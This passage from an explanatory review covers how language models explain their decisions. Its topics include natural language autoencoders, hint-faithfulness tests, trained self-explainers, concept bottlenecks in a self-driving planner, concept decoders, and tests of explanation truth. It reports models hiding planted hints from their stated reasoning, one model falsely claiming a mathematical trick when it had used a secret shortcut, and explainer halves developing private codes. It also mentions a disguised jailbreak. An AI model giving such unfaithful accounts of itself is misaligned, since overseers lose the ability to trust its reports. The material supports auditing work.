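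Some of their tests suggest that the texts contain information the target model cannot easily report. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from an NLA's texts than from the essay itself. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could do well from the essay alone.

Every test score rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but some later fell while reconstruction continued to improve. For example, the texts became less likely to name a plausible method behind a maths answer the model had given without showing its working. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for reconstruction may crowd out information useful to an auditor. Anyone building an NLA therefore has to test the texts themselves to decide when to stop training, rather than rely on the FVE alone.

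## Asking or training a model to explain itself

A user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer by sending one more message, whereas an NLA takes days of training on expensive hardware. The reply is in ordinary English, and the user can ask follow-up questions. For example, if the lender's email model does not escalate a complaint, a member of staff can ask it why.

Suppose a model makes a decision about a customer's email and, when asked why, replies that the customer sounded calm. The model wrote that reply piece by piece, starting from a text that already contained the email, its decision and the question. The reply is a likely continuation of that text whether or not the customer's tone influenced the decision. The network can draw on activations it computed while deciding, so the reply may partly reflect the actual cause. But ordinary training mostly rewards replies that people find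 convincing or helpful, and nobody checks the stated reasons against the computation.

The wording of the question can also distort the reply, because models tend to agree with their users. Herrewijnen and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt self-explanations. They add that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse.

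### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can test a model's explanations of its own answers by asking it the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "The answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention it.

Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that planted features of this kind could sway a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The models generally rationalized the biased answer, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the planted hint, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports acknowledgement rates as low as 25 percent.

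*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on reasoning models that anyone can download. The rates at which they acknowledged hints differed by 50 percentage points across the models. Rates were lowest for hints that relied on social pressure. Models acknowledged 35.5 percent of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9 percent of hints that invited them to defer to someone's opinion. The researchers had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in metadata or in grading information.

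These rates may make models seem less open about hints than they are, because a model's reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it, and a program that searches for explicit mentions would miss that. The rates may also overstate how much a lay reader would learn, since that reader may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a gap between how often models acknowledge hints in their thinking and how often they do so in their final answers.

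Hint tests also yield fewer usable cases with recent models, because the tests work only if the hint changes the answer and these models are harder to sway. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that the company had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

### What self-explanations get right

The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses slightly different versions of a question and needs no planted hints. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models tested. Any sensible-sounding reason might help a little, so the researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

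The models' own explanations eliminated 30 to 36 percent of the prediction errors, depending on the family, and the substitutes eliminated 28 to 33 percent. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This included Gemma 3, which doesn't write out its thinking first and so had no written reasoning to draw on. Still, the substitute explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, although the model that wrote them had no information about the target except its answer.

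Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Nothing in the first explanation indicated that the sex of the victims mattered.

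Overall, explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where they eliminated 6 percent of errors, compared with 43 percent for questions about diabetes. In a task about predicting income, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did, so the models were not systematically hiding social bias. The researchers think the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

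The positive results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can correctly describe how a model usually weighs age and chest pain while omitting a stray influence on one answer. Self-explanations may therefore give a reader a rough idea of which factors a model usually uses, but they are a poor basis for contesting a decision, because the reader would need to find the stray influence.

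### Training on the results of experiments

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a target model, turned the results into short sentences, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce those sentences. The answer key therefore came from experiments rather than from whatever the model happened to say about itself. It describes the target model, whereas the answer key for an activation oracle describes the input text. The researchers tried three kinds of question.

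One task is to describe what a feature encodes. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into a few active features from a learned list. If a feature is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct description is "city names". The explainer receives the feature as a list of numbers in place of a word and writes the description. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, where a language model had labelled each feature after reading the passages that activate it.

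Another task is to predict the effect of replacing a model's internal activations. For example, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers then replace its activations at one word, across a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". Depending on the word and the layers, the answer either stays the same or changes to "Italy". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, what the new answer is.

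Finally, to study which input words mattered, the researchers returned to the hint experiments. They ran the target model on a multiple-choice question with a hint, then again without the hint. The explainer read the version with the hint and had to state how the answer would change if the hint were removed.

The table gives the share of predictions that were entirely correct when Qwen3-8B was the target.

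| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in two-thirds of the test cases, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. (Li and colleagues compare this with the 2025 hint study, which they summarise as finding that models never report a hint, although the models in that study sometimes did.) Training improved the predictions greatly, but about one in six was still wrong. The trained explainer can report, for example, that the answer would change to B, but it has not learned to explain why the hint affected the answer.

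### What privileged access can mean

Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. They call this advantage *privileged access*.

For feature descriptions, the main target was Llama-3.1-8B. The best explainers were Llama-3.1-8B itself and its near-identical predecessor, Llama-3-8B. A version trained for chat scored a few points lower. Qwen3-8B did much worse, as did Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times the size of the target. Llama-3.1-8B also learned faster than Qwen3-8B. With 0.8 percent of the training data, it reached 71 percent of its final score on one measure, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 percent of its own final score, which was lower.

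The researchers checked for some simpler explanations of the explainer's performance. A program that copied the description of the most similar training feature did worse than the trained Llama, so the explainer had learned to do more than find the closest match. For the replaced activations, they balanced the examples so that an explainer could not do well only by learning which words and layers usually matter.

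There are two exceptions, in which another model outperformed the target. Gemma-2-9B scored 43 percent at describing its own features, while its chat-trained version scored 57 percent on the same features and Llama scored 34 percent. Chat training therefore made a bigger difference than the choice between Gemma and Llama. In the hint task, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although each model was better at explaining itself than at explaining the other. A sufficiently capable model can evidently overcome the target's advantage in explaining itself.

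"Privileged access" here means that a model can use information about itself more easily than another model can. The feature experiment doesn't show that a model has private information about itself, as a person has about a headache, because every explainer received the same numbers, and anyone who has the model can copy them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with activations in its own format, while another model has to learn to convert them.

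The results from Li and colleagues fit this reading well. Explainers generally did better the more closely their own activations resembled the target's. Llama-3.1-70B needed an extra layer to convert the target's activations into its own format. When the researchers trained that layer in advance to match the two formats, the model described whole activations 2.7 times better than when the layer started from random values. Much of the model's disadvantage therefore came from the difference in formats.

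The hint task needs a different account because the explainer receives only text there. A copy of Qwen can take a shortcut by answering the question itself and ignoring the hint. Its answer will usually match the target's, which helps it predict Qwen but doesn't require any insight into how the hint changed Qwen's answer.

The model is also not explaining itself in the strict sense, because training changes the explainer while the target stays fixed. By the end they are two different models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

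Studies of other abilities give mixed results. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Song and colleagues found no such advantage in grammar, where models' stated judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found that models sometimes detected and named a concept, such as writing in capitals, that he had inserted into their activations.

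*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a model should count as introspecting only if it reports its own state better than another model could from the same outside information. The researchers tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models wrote a sentence and judged whether their temperature had been high or low, and other models judged the same sentences. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging other models'. A model can give a correct report just by noticing that a sentence is strange.

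It is still unknown whether models have any privileged access to their own computations before fine-tuning. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals in their own activations, but takes no position on this question. It suggests training a different explainer to predict the original model's responses, a comparison that any claim of privileged access needs. A letter to a loan applicant deserves no extra trust for coming "from the model itself", because the model's advantage in explaining itself is a few points in some tests and disappears in others.

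### Matching stated reasons to attributions

Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the results of experiments. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their answers in free text and used feature attributions to decide which explanations to reward.

The model first answers a multiple-choice question, and a program measures how much each word of the question contributed to the answer. The model then writes five explanations. For each, the program measures how much each word of the question contributed to the writing of the explanation. Finally, it compares the two rankings of words using Spearman's rank correlation:

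$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose the words "injury", "refund" and "Monday" rank first, second and third for the answer, but "injury" and "refund" swap places for the explanation. The differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical rankings would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.

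In one example, the answer "windy" depended mainly on the words "sails" and "windy" in the question. The best explanation, which scored 0.25, was about wind filling the sails, while the worst, which scored 0.08, focused on calm seas. The researchers used pairs like this to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring explanation. They call the property *self-consistency*.

The gains were consistent but small. For the larger of two Llama models, the average correlation on common-sense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy barely changed. On a set of science questions, the worst score went from −0.019 to 0.018, close to zero both times, though the paper reports that training nearly doubled it. Training on the best explanations alone, without the worst ones for contrast, reduced the average correlation to 0.11.

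Models trained with LIME or a gradient-based method also improved on new sets of questions, but mostly only when measured with the method used in training. Admoni and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked the five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. The methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20 percent of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60 percent. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures, although the researchers call the agreement they found moderate. On this evidence, a developer who switched attribution methods would be rewarding essentially unrelated explanations.

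A deeper problem is that the score depends on which words influenced the explanation, not on what the explanation claims. Suppose the lender's email model ignored a complaint mainly because of the customer's postcode, and then wrote, "Her postcode played no part in this decision." The postcode in the email would strongly influence that sentence, so the explanation could score well even though it is false.

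Admoni and colleagues asked three people to rate 80 explanations for plausibility. The ratings were almost the same with the training (2.88 out of 3) as without it (2.92), which shows that training left the text readable. The researchers did not test whether readers learned more from the text, and leave that for future work.

### Errors in the answer key

A model trained on experimental results can at best learn what the experiments show. Random mistakes in the training data do limited damage. Li and colleagues studied a feature that was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its Neuronpedia label mentioned technical computing terms. The trained explainer, which had learned from thousands of mostly reasonable labels, correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts.

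Systematic mistakes are different, because the explainer learns them as though they were true. Neuronpedia's labels summarise the text on which a feature is active, which can differ from what the model uses the feature for, as Huang and colleagues found with neurons. An explainer trained on such labels will confuse the two for every feature.

Removing words can also miss a phrase's influence when another phrase would have the same effect. Suppose a complaint mentions both an injury and a lawyer, and either would be enough for the email model to escalate it. If the lender removes only the injury, the model still escalates because of the lawyer, and vice versa, so neither seems to matter. An explainer trained on thousands of these tests would learn to report that neither did. The lender could test pairs of phrases as well, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the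 email.

Li and colleagues warn that accurate-sounding self-descriptions could lead users to trust a model too much, and they recommend checking these descriptions against direct experiments when the stakes are high. They also suggest reversing the training, so that a model's behaviour changes to match its explanation. If the email model's explanation is that it ignores postcodes, the lender could train it until it does. The explanation would then be accurate for future decisions, but a customer whose complaint the old model rejected would still need an explanation of that model.

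For that customer, the lender may not need a trained explainer. It can delete the postcode from her email, run the old model again and tell her the result. Training an explainer is worthwhile when someone has thousands of such questions, too many to test one by one.

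## Building explanations that can be traced to the computation

Rerunning the email model without the postcode helps only if the lender already suspects that the postcode matters. A developer who controls the training can build the model so that every decision has to pass through named quantities, such as "customer reports an injury". The explanation then consists of the values of those quantities, and anyone who can run the model can change one and see whether the decision changes.

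*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, known as a concept bottleneck. One part of the model turns the input into scores for named concepts, and another part computes the output from those scores. Training penalises errors in both the concept scores and the output, so it needs examples labelled with the correct concepts and output.

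Suppose a very simple driving model scores two concepts from 0 to 1, "approaching stopped vehicle" ($s$) and "close to cyclist" ($c$), and brakes whenever

$$2s + 3c > 1$$

If $s$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.05, the total is 1.95 and the car brakes. Setting $s$ to 0 lowers the total to 0.15, and the car drives on. Setting $c$ to 0 instead lowers it only to 1.80, and the car still brakes. The model therefore braked because of the stopped-vehicle score, whether or not a stopped vehicle was on the road.

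### A planner that has to use the names

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) applies this idea to a real self-driving car. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net explains the car's planner, the neural network that summarises camera and laser-sensor data and then chooses a path.

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of the planner, where it converts the internal summary into concepts. The last part of the planner has to use those concepts to decide what the car does next. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds that the main version sends the concept outputs to the stage that scores possible paths.

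The driver sees labels such as "Close to Cyclist" on a display. CW-Net doesn't produce free text or use a language model to write the explanation, so it can't generate a fluent but made-up reason. It also can't answer follow-up questions. A language model could turn the labels into sentences, but that would carry the same risks as having it write from a SHAP table.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to imitate the driving decisions of existing planners. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that its driving performance was within 1 percent of that of top driving algorithms. Tomov is one of the researchers and works for Motional, so this is not an independent assessment. An average can also hide differences in rare situations, which are often the ones people want explained.

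The researchers call the explanations causally faithful because the concepts help determine the path, but this applies only to the planner with CW-Net installed. If a company put CW-Net in its test cars but not in the rest of its fleet, the labels would be only indirect evidence about the other cars, however well CW-Net imitated their driving.

### Why the car stopped

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

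The car also kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area. According to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, the display showed a raised value for "Close to another vehicle". The driver in effect tested this explanation by changing the car's position relative to the parked cars, after which the value fell and the car drove on.

In the most serious case, the car always stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner had taken him into account. But the cyclist concept stayed almost inactive, and the path the planner had chosen would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system had stopped the car. After seeing the display, the driver was more careful around the cyclist.

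The display alone could not have explained this stop. It showed that the planner was not reacting to the cyclist, but Tomov reports that follow-up analysis established that the emergency backup system had braked. Explaining the stop to a passenger requires that system's log as well as the planner's concepts.

The researchers then tested the explanations online with a larger group that included non-experts, using real driving situations from Las Vegas. Participants received different amounts of information about the concepts as they watched the car's behaviour. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved participants' predictions of what the car would do, but it gives no figures, and a statistically significant gain can be small. According to Centrum.cz, the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition. This is encouraging for lay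 readers, although predicting a car's behaviour from a recording is easier than taking over from it in traffic.

### Information that leaks around the names

Even if the planner is guaranteed to use a score called "close to cyclist", that score can contain information about things other than cyclists. Suppose the score is 0.90 on dry roads and 0.97 on wet ones. The last part of the planner can then learn to brake earlier when the score is above 0.95. The display shows "Close to Cyclist" in both cases, so people reading it can't tell that the planner reacts to wet roads.

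Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, as

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

Here $C$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}$ is the model's version of it, $Y$ is the correct output, and $I$ measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Suppose every scene has a cyclist, half the roads are wet, and the car should brake early only on wet roads. The true concept $C$ is always "yes", so it gives 0 bits of information about whether to brake early. The model's score $\hat{C}$ gives 1 bit, which is enough to determine the correct output.

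*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes corrections unreliable. An engineer who fixed a missed cyclist by setting the cyclist score to 1 would also trigger the braking for wet roads. Rounding every score to yes or no prevents this kind of leakage, but a possible cyclist scored at 0.55 then counts the same as an obvious one scored at 0.99.

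*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares task leakage in four designs for image classification, using one training run of each. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two newer designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's answer depends on its concepts.

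Part of the difficulty is that someone has to choose the concepts in advance. If nobody included wet roads as a concept, a planner without leakage could not respond to them. Leakage can therefore improve the driving while making the explanation less complete.

### A much larger vocabulary

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs put a concept layer into a language model called Steerling-8B. No existing concept list was large enough, so they extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text.

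Even a list that long can't cover everything, and one solution is to give the model a separate channel for information that no named concept covers. Steerling-8B scores each possible next word by adding up contributions, so its developers can calculate exactly how much came from each concept. Suppose a similar email model gives "escalate" a score of 3.0, with 1.2 from "injury", 0.5 from "legal action" and 1.3 from the unnamed information. A letter that mentioned only the two concepts would be accurate but account for just 57 percent of the score, though the lender could state how much was missing.

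The concept layer makes up 4 percent of the model. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that larger models relied more on the concepts. These are the developer's own results. The method does not explain existing models, so a developer would have to train a new model in this way.

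### An explainer limited to a few concepts

A bottleneck can also go in the explainer, so that the target model stays unchanged. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) splits the explainer into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder has a list of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the target model's activations. At each position in the text, it scores every concept and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. The decoder, a copy of the target model with an adapter, receives only these concepts and a question.

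With five concepts and room for two, the scores might be:

| Concept | Score | Passed to the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Injury | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Postcode | 0.9 | 0 |
| Anger | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dates | 0.2 | 0 |

The decoder could not use the postcode concept in its answer, even if the target model had used the postcode. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select different concepts for different questions.

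The researchers divided web passages into three parts and ran the target, Llama-3.1-8B, on the first two. The encoder received the activations from the middle part, and the decoder predicted the last part. Training adjusted the concepts to improve these predictions. An automated system described each concept only after training, using the passages that activated it most. The researchers also trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumed about its user.

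The descriptions can be hard to interpret. In one test, the target model had information that its user was male, and the descriptions of the relevant concepts referred to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An auditor can work out the connection, but a lay reader might think the model had confused the user with someone else.

In one experiment, researchers gave the target model a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about a large prime number. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to respond that it had used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than the target model did, but it did best when the researchers removed the bottleneck and gave it the full activations.

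The same conflict appeared with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the dangerous subject in 50 percent of cases, compared with less than 30 percent for the methods without a bottleneck. With a more complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate. An auditor therefore can't always trace the most informative answer to a few concepts.

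Huang and colleagues also used the concepts to check a surprising answer. The target refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether the target was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts and responsibility.

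They treat this as independent support for the decoder's answer because a different system wrote the descriptions. But the decoder had received those same concepts as input, so agreement is less surprising than it would be between two separate measurements. The description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active for many harmless requests too. At most, the result shows that the activations contained something related to law, not why the target refused.

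Better evidence supported the explanation of another surprising answer. The target model often answered that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, and the decoder's explanations mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Meng and colleagues had earlier found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected errors of this kind. Their experiment changed the target model's computation, which the decoder's explanation alone does not do.

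### Private codes

This explainer's concepts limit what its decoder can use, but the two halves of an NLA can pass information through any words that help reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the two halves would develop a private code. He trained small language models on artificial stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He read the activation after the first three of these but before the last two, so he knew exactly what it could contain.

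The test changes one claim in the NLA's text and measures how far the reconstruction score falls, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the score falls by more than 0.05, the reconstruction depends on that claim. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's text put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94.

| Claim in the text | Truth | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
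| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false words and barely used the only true one. "Paint" described an activity that had not yet appeared in the story, so the activation could not have contained the correct answer. The word helped the reconstructor for some other reason.

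Private codes developed in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto measured them by subtracting the share of claims that were true from the share that the reconstruction depended on. For example, if the reconstruction depended on the stated place in 80 percent of stories but the place was correct in 20 percent, the gap would be 0.60. The actual gaps ranged from 0.30 to 0.80.

He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on that verbalizer's texts. For the coded parts of the stories, the share of claims that mattered fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims still mattered, which suggests that the code was specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor, and that the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

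The artificial stories make the result unusually clear, but they have little in common with ordinary text. Dingeto also tested a released NLA for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found a different problem. Only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims measurably affected the reconstruction, though this is probably an underestimate because the test is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing the texts lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.84 to 0.75, while hiding the content words lowered it to 0.04. The score therefore depended mostly on the general meaning of the texts.

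### Training the target to be readable

Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction did not solve the problem. It learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised its reward without making more of the individual claims matter. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the target model instead. During training, simple classifiers read the target's activations and try to identify chosen facts, and the target is penalised when they fail:

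$$\text{total loss} = \text{language loss} + w \times \text{classifier loss}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much readability counts compared with predicting text. Dingeto checked the result by training new classifiers, because the original ones and the target might have learned an encoding specific to each other.

With the artificial stories, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. For 64 chosen words, new classifiers had a 0.97 to 0.99 chance of ranking a case with the word above one without it, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the ordinary model. But only 44 percent of the words the NLA stated were correct, up from 6 percent. A list of what the classifiers found would be more useful to a lay reader than the NLA's text.

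Making 64 words readable raised the language loss by 0.010, which Dingeto could not distinguish from zero. Making 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20, which means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 13 to 18 percent lower. RECAP made it no easier to catch false claims for words outside the chosen list, so an auditor has to know in advance which facts will matter.

RECAP also shows only that the activation contains a fact. When Dingeto replaced the activations, the target's behaviour barely changed, so a model can store a readable fact without using it. The lender couldn't rule that out for its email model without changing a stored fact, such as the customer's injury, and checking whether the decision changed.

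Most lenders could not apply RECAP themselves, because they would buy or rent a language model from a company that controls the training. Predictive concept decoders need less access, but still require the model's activations. Even a lender that bought a model trained with RECAP could lose the benefit by training it further on its own emails. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the classifiers, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the classifier penalty every tenth step preserved most of it.

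## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

Few companies will train their models to be readable, so most explanations need testing after they are written. Suppose an explainer reads the activations of the lender's email model and writes, "The customer reports an injury but sounds calm, so the model is treating this as a routine complaint." A reader can confirm the injury by checking the email, but the email doesn't show whether the model is treating the complaint as routine or whether the customer's tone is the reason.

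A careful evaluator would start with the cheapest check, which needs only the email, and finish with experiments inside the model.

### Removing the activations

The evaluator gives a language model the email and the question, but no activations. If this model answers as well as the explainer, the explainer's accuracy is no evidence that it got any information from the activations. The comparison is fairest when both are the same model, because a weaker model without activations would make the explainer look better than it is.

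In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this check on six tasks that earlier studies had used to evaluate such tools. The target model processed a text about a subject such as the United States, and the explainer had to use the activations to name something related to it, such as the dollar. With Llama as both target and explainer, the trained decoder from LatentQA was right 64 percent of the time on average, and so was the same Llama model given only the text. With Ministral, another open model, the decoder averaged 61 percent and the text-only model 68 percent. Patchscopes, which needs no training, scored 38 percent with Llama and 27 percent with Ministral, even though it got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer.

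The results behind these averages varied by task. The Llama decoder did better than text alone at naming an athlete's sport (84 percent versus 76 percent) but worse at naming the country a food comes from (45 percent versus 58 percent).

The researchers then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain the decoder's success. They trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model that never received the activations. The Llama model also averaged 64 percent. The decoder could therefore have worked by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

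An explainer's own knowledge is a problem whenever it differs from the target's. Li and colleagues gave the two models different knowledge and found that the explainers' answers often reflected their own knowledge instead of the target's. An explainer for the email model might similarly describe an injured customer as angry just because injured customers usually are. Using an explainer from another model family didn't help in Li and colleagues' tests. A Ministral decoder trained to read Llama's activations scored at most 20 percent on any of the six tasks.

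An explainer can pass this test only on questions that the text doesn't settle. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the general point that adding activations to the text can help only with those questions. The secret-word tests for activation oracles ask this kind of question, because the word never appears in the prompt.

Even a pass needs careful interpretation, since other methods might extract the same secret. The paper cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, on which tools without access to the models' internals did better than tools that read activations. It also describes a proposed test in which an experimenter would alter the target's activations while leaving the conversation unchanged. This would produce two internal states with the same transcript, so anyone reading only the transcript would have to guess which state the model was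 in.

### Changing one claim

The next test, which Dingeto also used on NLAs, changes one claim in an explanation and measures how much the reconstruction score falls. If a false version scores as well as a true one, a high score isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* applied this test to a released NLA for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using real conversations between people and chatbots. In one case, the NLA's text made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. A language model from outside the NLA wrote a second version that changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the version whose result was closer to the real activation won.

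The original explanation scored higher than texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than texts with one false claim 60.2 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 47 to 73 percent, so the result could be due to chance. But when the study swapped a word mechanically, without making sure that the new claim was false, the original scored higher only 48 to 51 percent of the time. The score may therefore depend slightly on whether the explanation is true.

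The study measures errors as angles between activations. The reconstruction from the original text was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. A false claim increased this by 0.06 degrees on average, while a text about another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. NLA training uses squared distance instead, which for two activations of length 1 is:

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

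Applying the formula to the average angles gives these approximate errors:

| Text given to the reconstructor | Angle | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.00° | 0.1456 |
| Original with one false claim | 22.06° | 0.1464 |
| True paraphrase | 23.78° | 0.1698 |
| Text about another activation | 45.86° | 0.6072 |

The false claim raises the squared error by about half a percent, while the text about another activation quadruples it. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim raises the error about 30 times as much as the false claim does. Training to reduce this error therefore does very little to make the verbalizer write "trademark" rather than "copyright".

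The false claim has so little effect partly because of the direction in which it moves the reconstruction. Replacing one word moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error. Someone standing 22 kilometres from a village who walks 1.6 kilometres at right angles to the road ends up hardly any further away:

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

If the verbalizer and the reconstructor shared a private code, it could also have distorted the comparison, because rivals written by an outside model would lack it. The study tested this by having the outside model reword explanations without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2 percent of the distance to another conversation's text. About one rewrite in 20 moved it by more than a quarter of that distance. But the rivals kept at least 96 percent of the original words,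 so unfamiliar wording can't explain the main result.

The 60 percent figure may still be too low, because it was calculated as if the NLA's original text were true. NLAs often confabulate, so some of the claims that the rivals replaced were probably already false. When both versions were false, even a perfect score could do no better than chance. The result also comes from a single NLA and only 35 conversations, and all the altered claims were about the conversation. The score might do better or worse on claims about the model's own reasoning.

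### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness arises because an explanation only has to identify the right activation to score well. They imagine an explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score little or not at all. They compare such an explanation to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him but is wrong about what he did.

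The best evidence that the descriptive part of an NLA's explanation matters is that Anthropic's researchers could steer a model by editing the text, as they did with the planned rhyme and the preference for even numbers. If the description were irrelevant, editing it should not have had this effect.

Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptive words can change the reconstruction, but they reply that each edit led the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the evidence came from the target's behaviour afterwards, not from the reconstruction score. They also offer a weaker reading of the number experiment. The push may have acted like an extra line in the prompt about a penalty, and if so, it doesn't show that the model had a belief about rewards.

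The steering results and the false-rival result are compatible because Anthropic's researchers rescaled each push, so an edit that barely changes the score can still have a large effect. Steering is good evidence only for the words that someone edited and tested, however well the whole text reconstructs the activation.

### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

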